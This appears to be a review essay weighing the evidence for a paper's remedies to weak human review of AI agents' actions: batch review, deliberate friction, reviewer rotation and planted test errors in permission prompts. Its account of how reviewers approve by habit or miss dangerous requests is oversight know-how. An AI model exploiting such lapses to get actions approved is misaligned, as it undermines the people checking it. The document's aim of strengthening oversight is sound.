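In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies and recommend using several together. The list includes reviewing actions in batches, adding deliberate friction, rotating people between tasks, enforcing breaks, training reviewers, and planting errors to test them. The evidence for these remedies varies a good deal.

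In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This should help people who can't judge an action in isolation, and it interrupts them less often. Mitchell and colleagues support it with an anonymous online guide to coding with agents and with studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, but those studies compared ways of displaying an agent's work and didn't test batches against prompts for single actions. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people worked faster when they reviewed a few steps at a time instead of a whole run. That is some indirect support for batches, though nobody in the experiment approved each action separately. Reviewing a batch after the agent has finished is also unsafe if the batch includes an irreversible action.

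Deliberate friction makes people think before they approve, for example by asking what assumption their approval rests on. It has the strongest experimental support of the three, though mostly from simpler decisions. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance, but people found the most effective versions frustrating. The results for plans are much weaker. People who had to name an assumption behind a plan changed their opinion of it, though not necessarily for the better, more often than people who weren't asked anything, but the difference wasn't significant after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

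Adding friction to every prompt would also take a lot of time. A ten-second question before each of 200 daily approvals would add up to 33 minutes, and people could easily get used to answering it without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues sensibly suggest using such questions at high-stakes moments.

Rotation means moving people between tasks, or having them sometimes do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite two studies for it, one on monitoring automated systems (1996) and one on supervising several uncrewed vehicles (2013). Both are relevant to someone watching an agent run, and the older research on monitoring gives some reason to think that occasionally handing a task back to a person makes them more attentive afterwards. Neither study tested people who approve an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest handing a long run to a fresh reviewer, but this could make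 review worse, because the new person would be less tired but wouldn't know what the agent had already done.

Planted errors may be the most useful remedy for testing the explanations. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on airport security, where screeners see fake threats among the real bags. A company could do the same with permission prompts, using dangerous requests that can't actually run. This would make dangerous requests less rare and show reviewers what they had missed. The company could also measure directly how often reviewers catch these requests. It could then randomly give some reviewers a break, a different-looking prompt or a fuller explanation, and see which helped. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.
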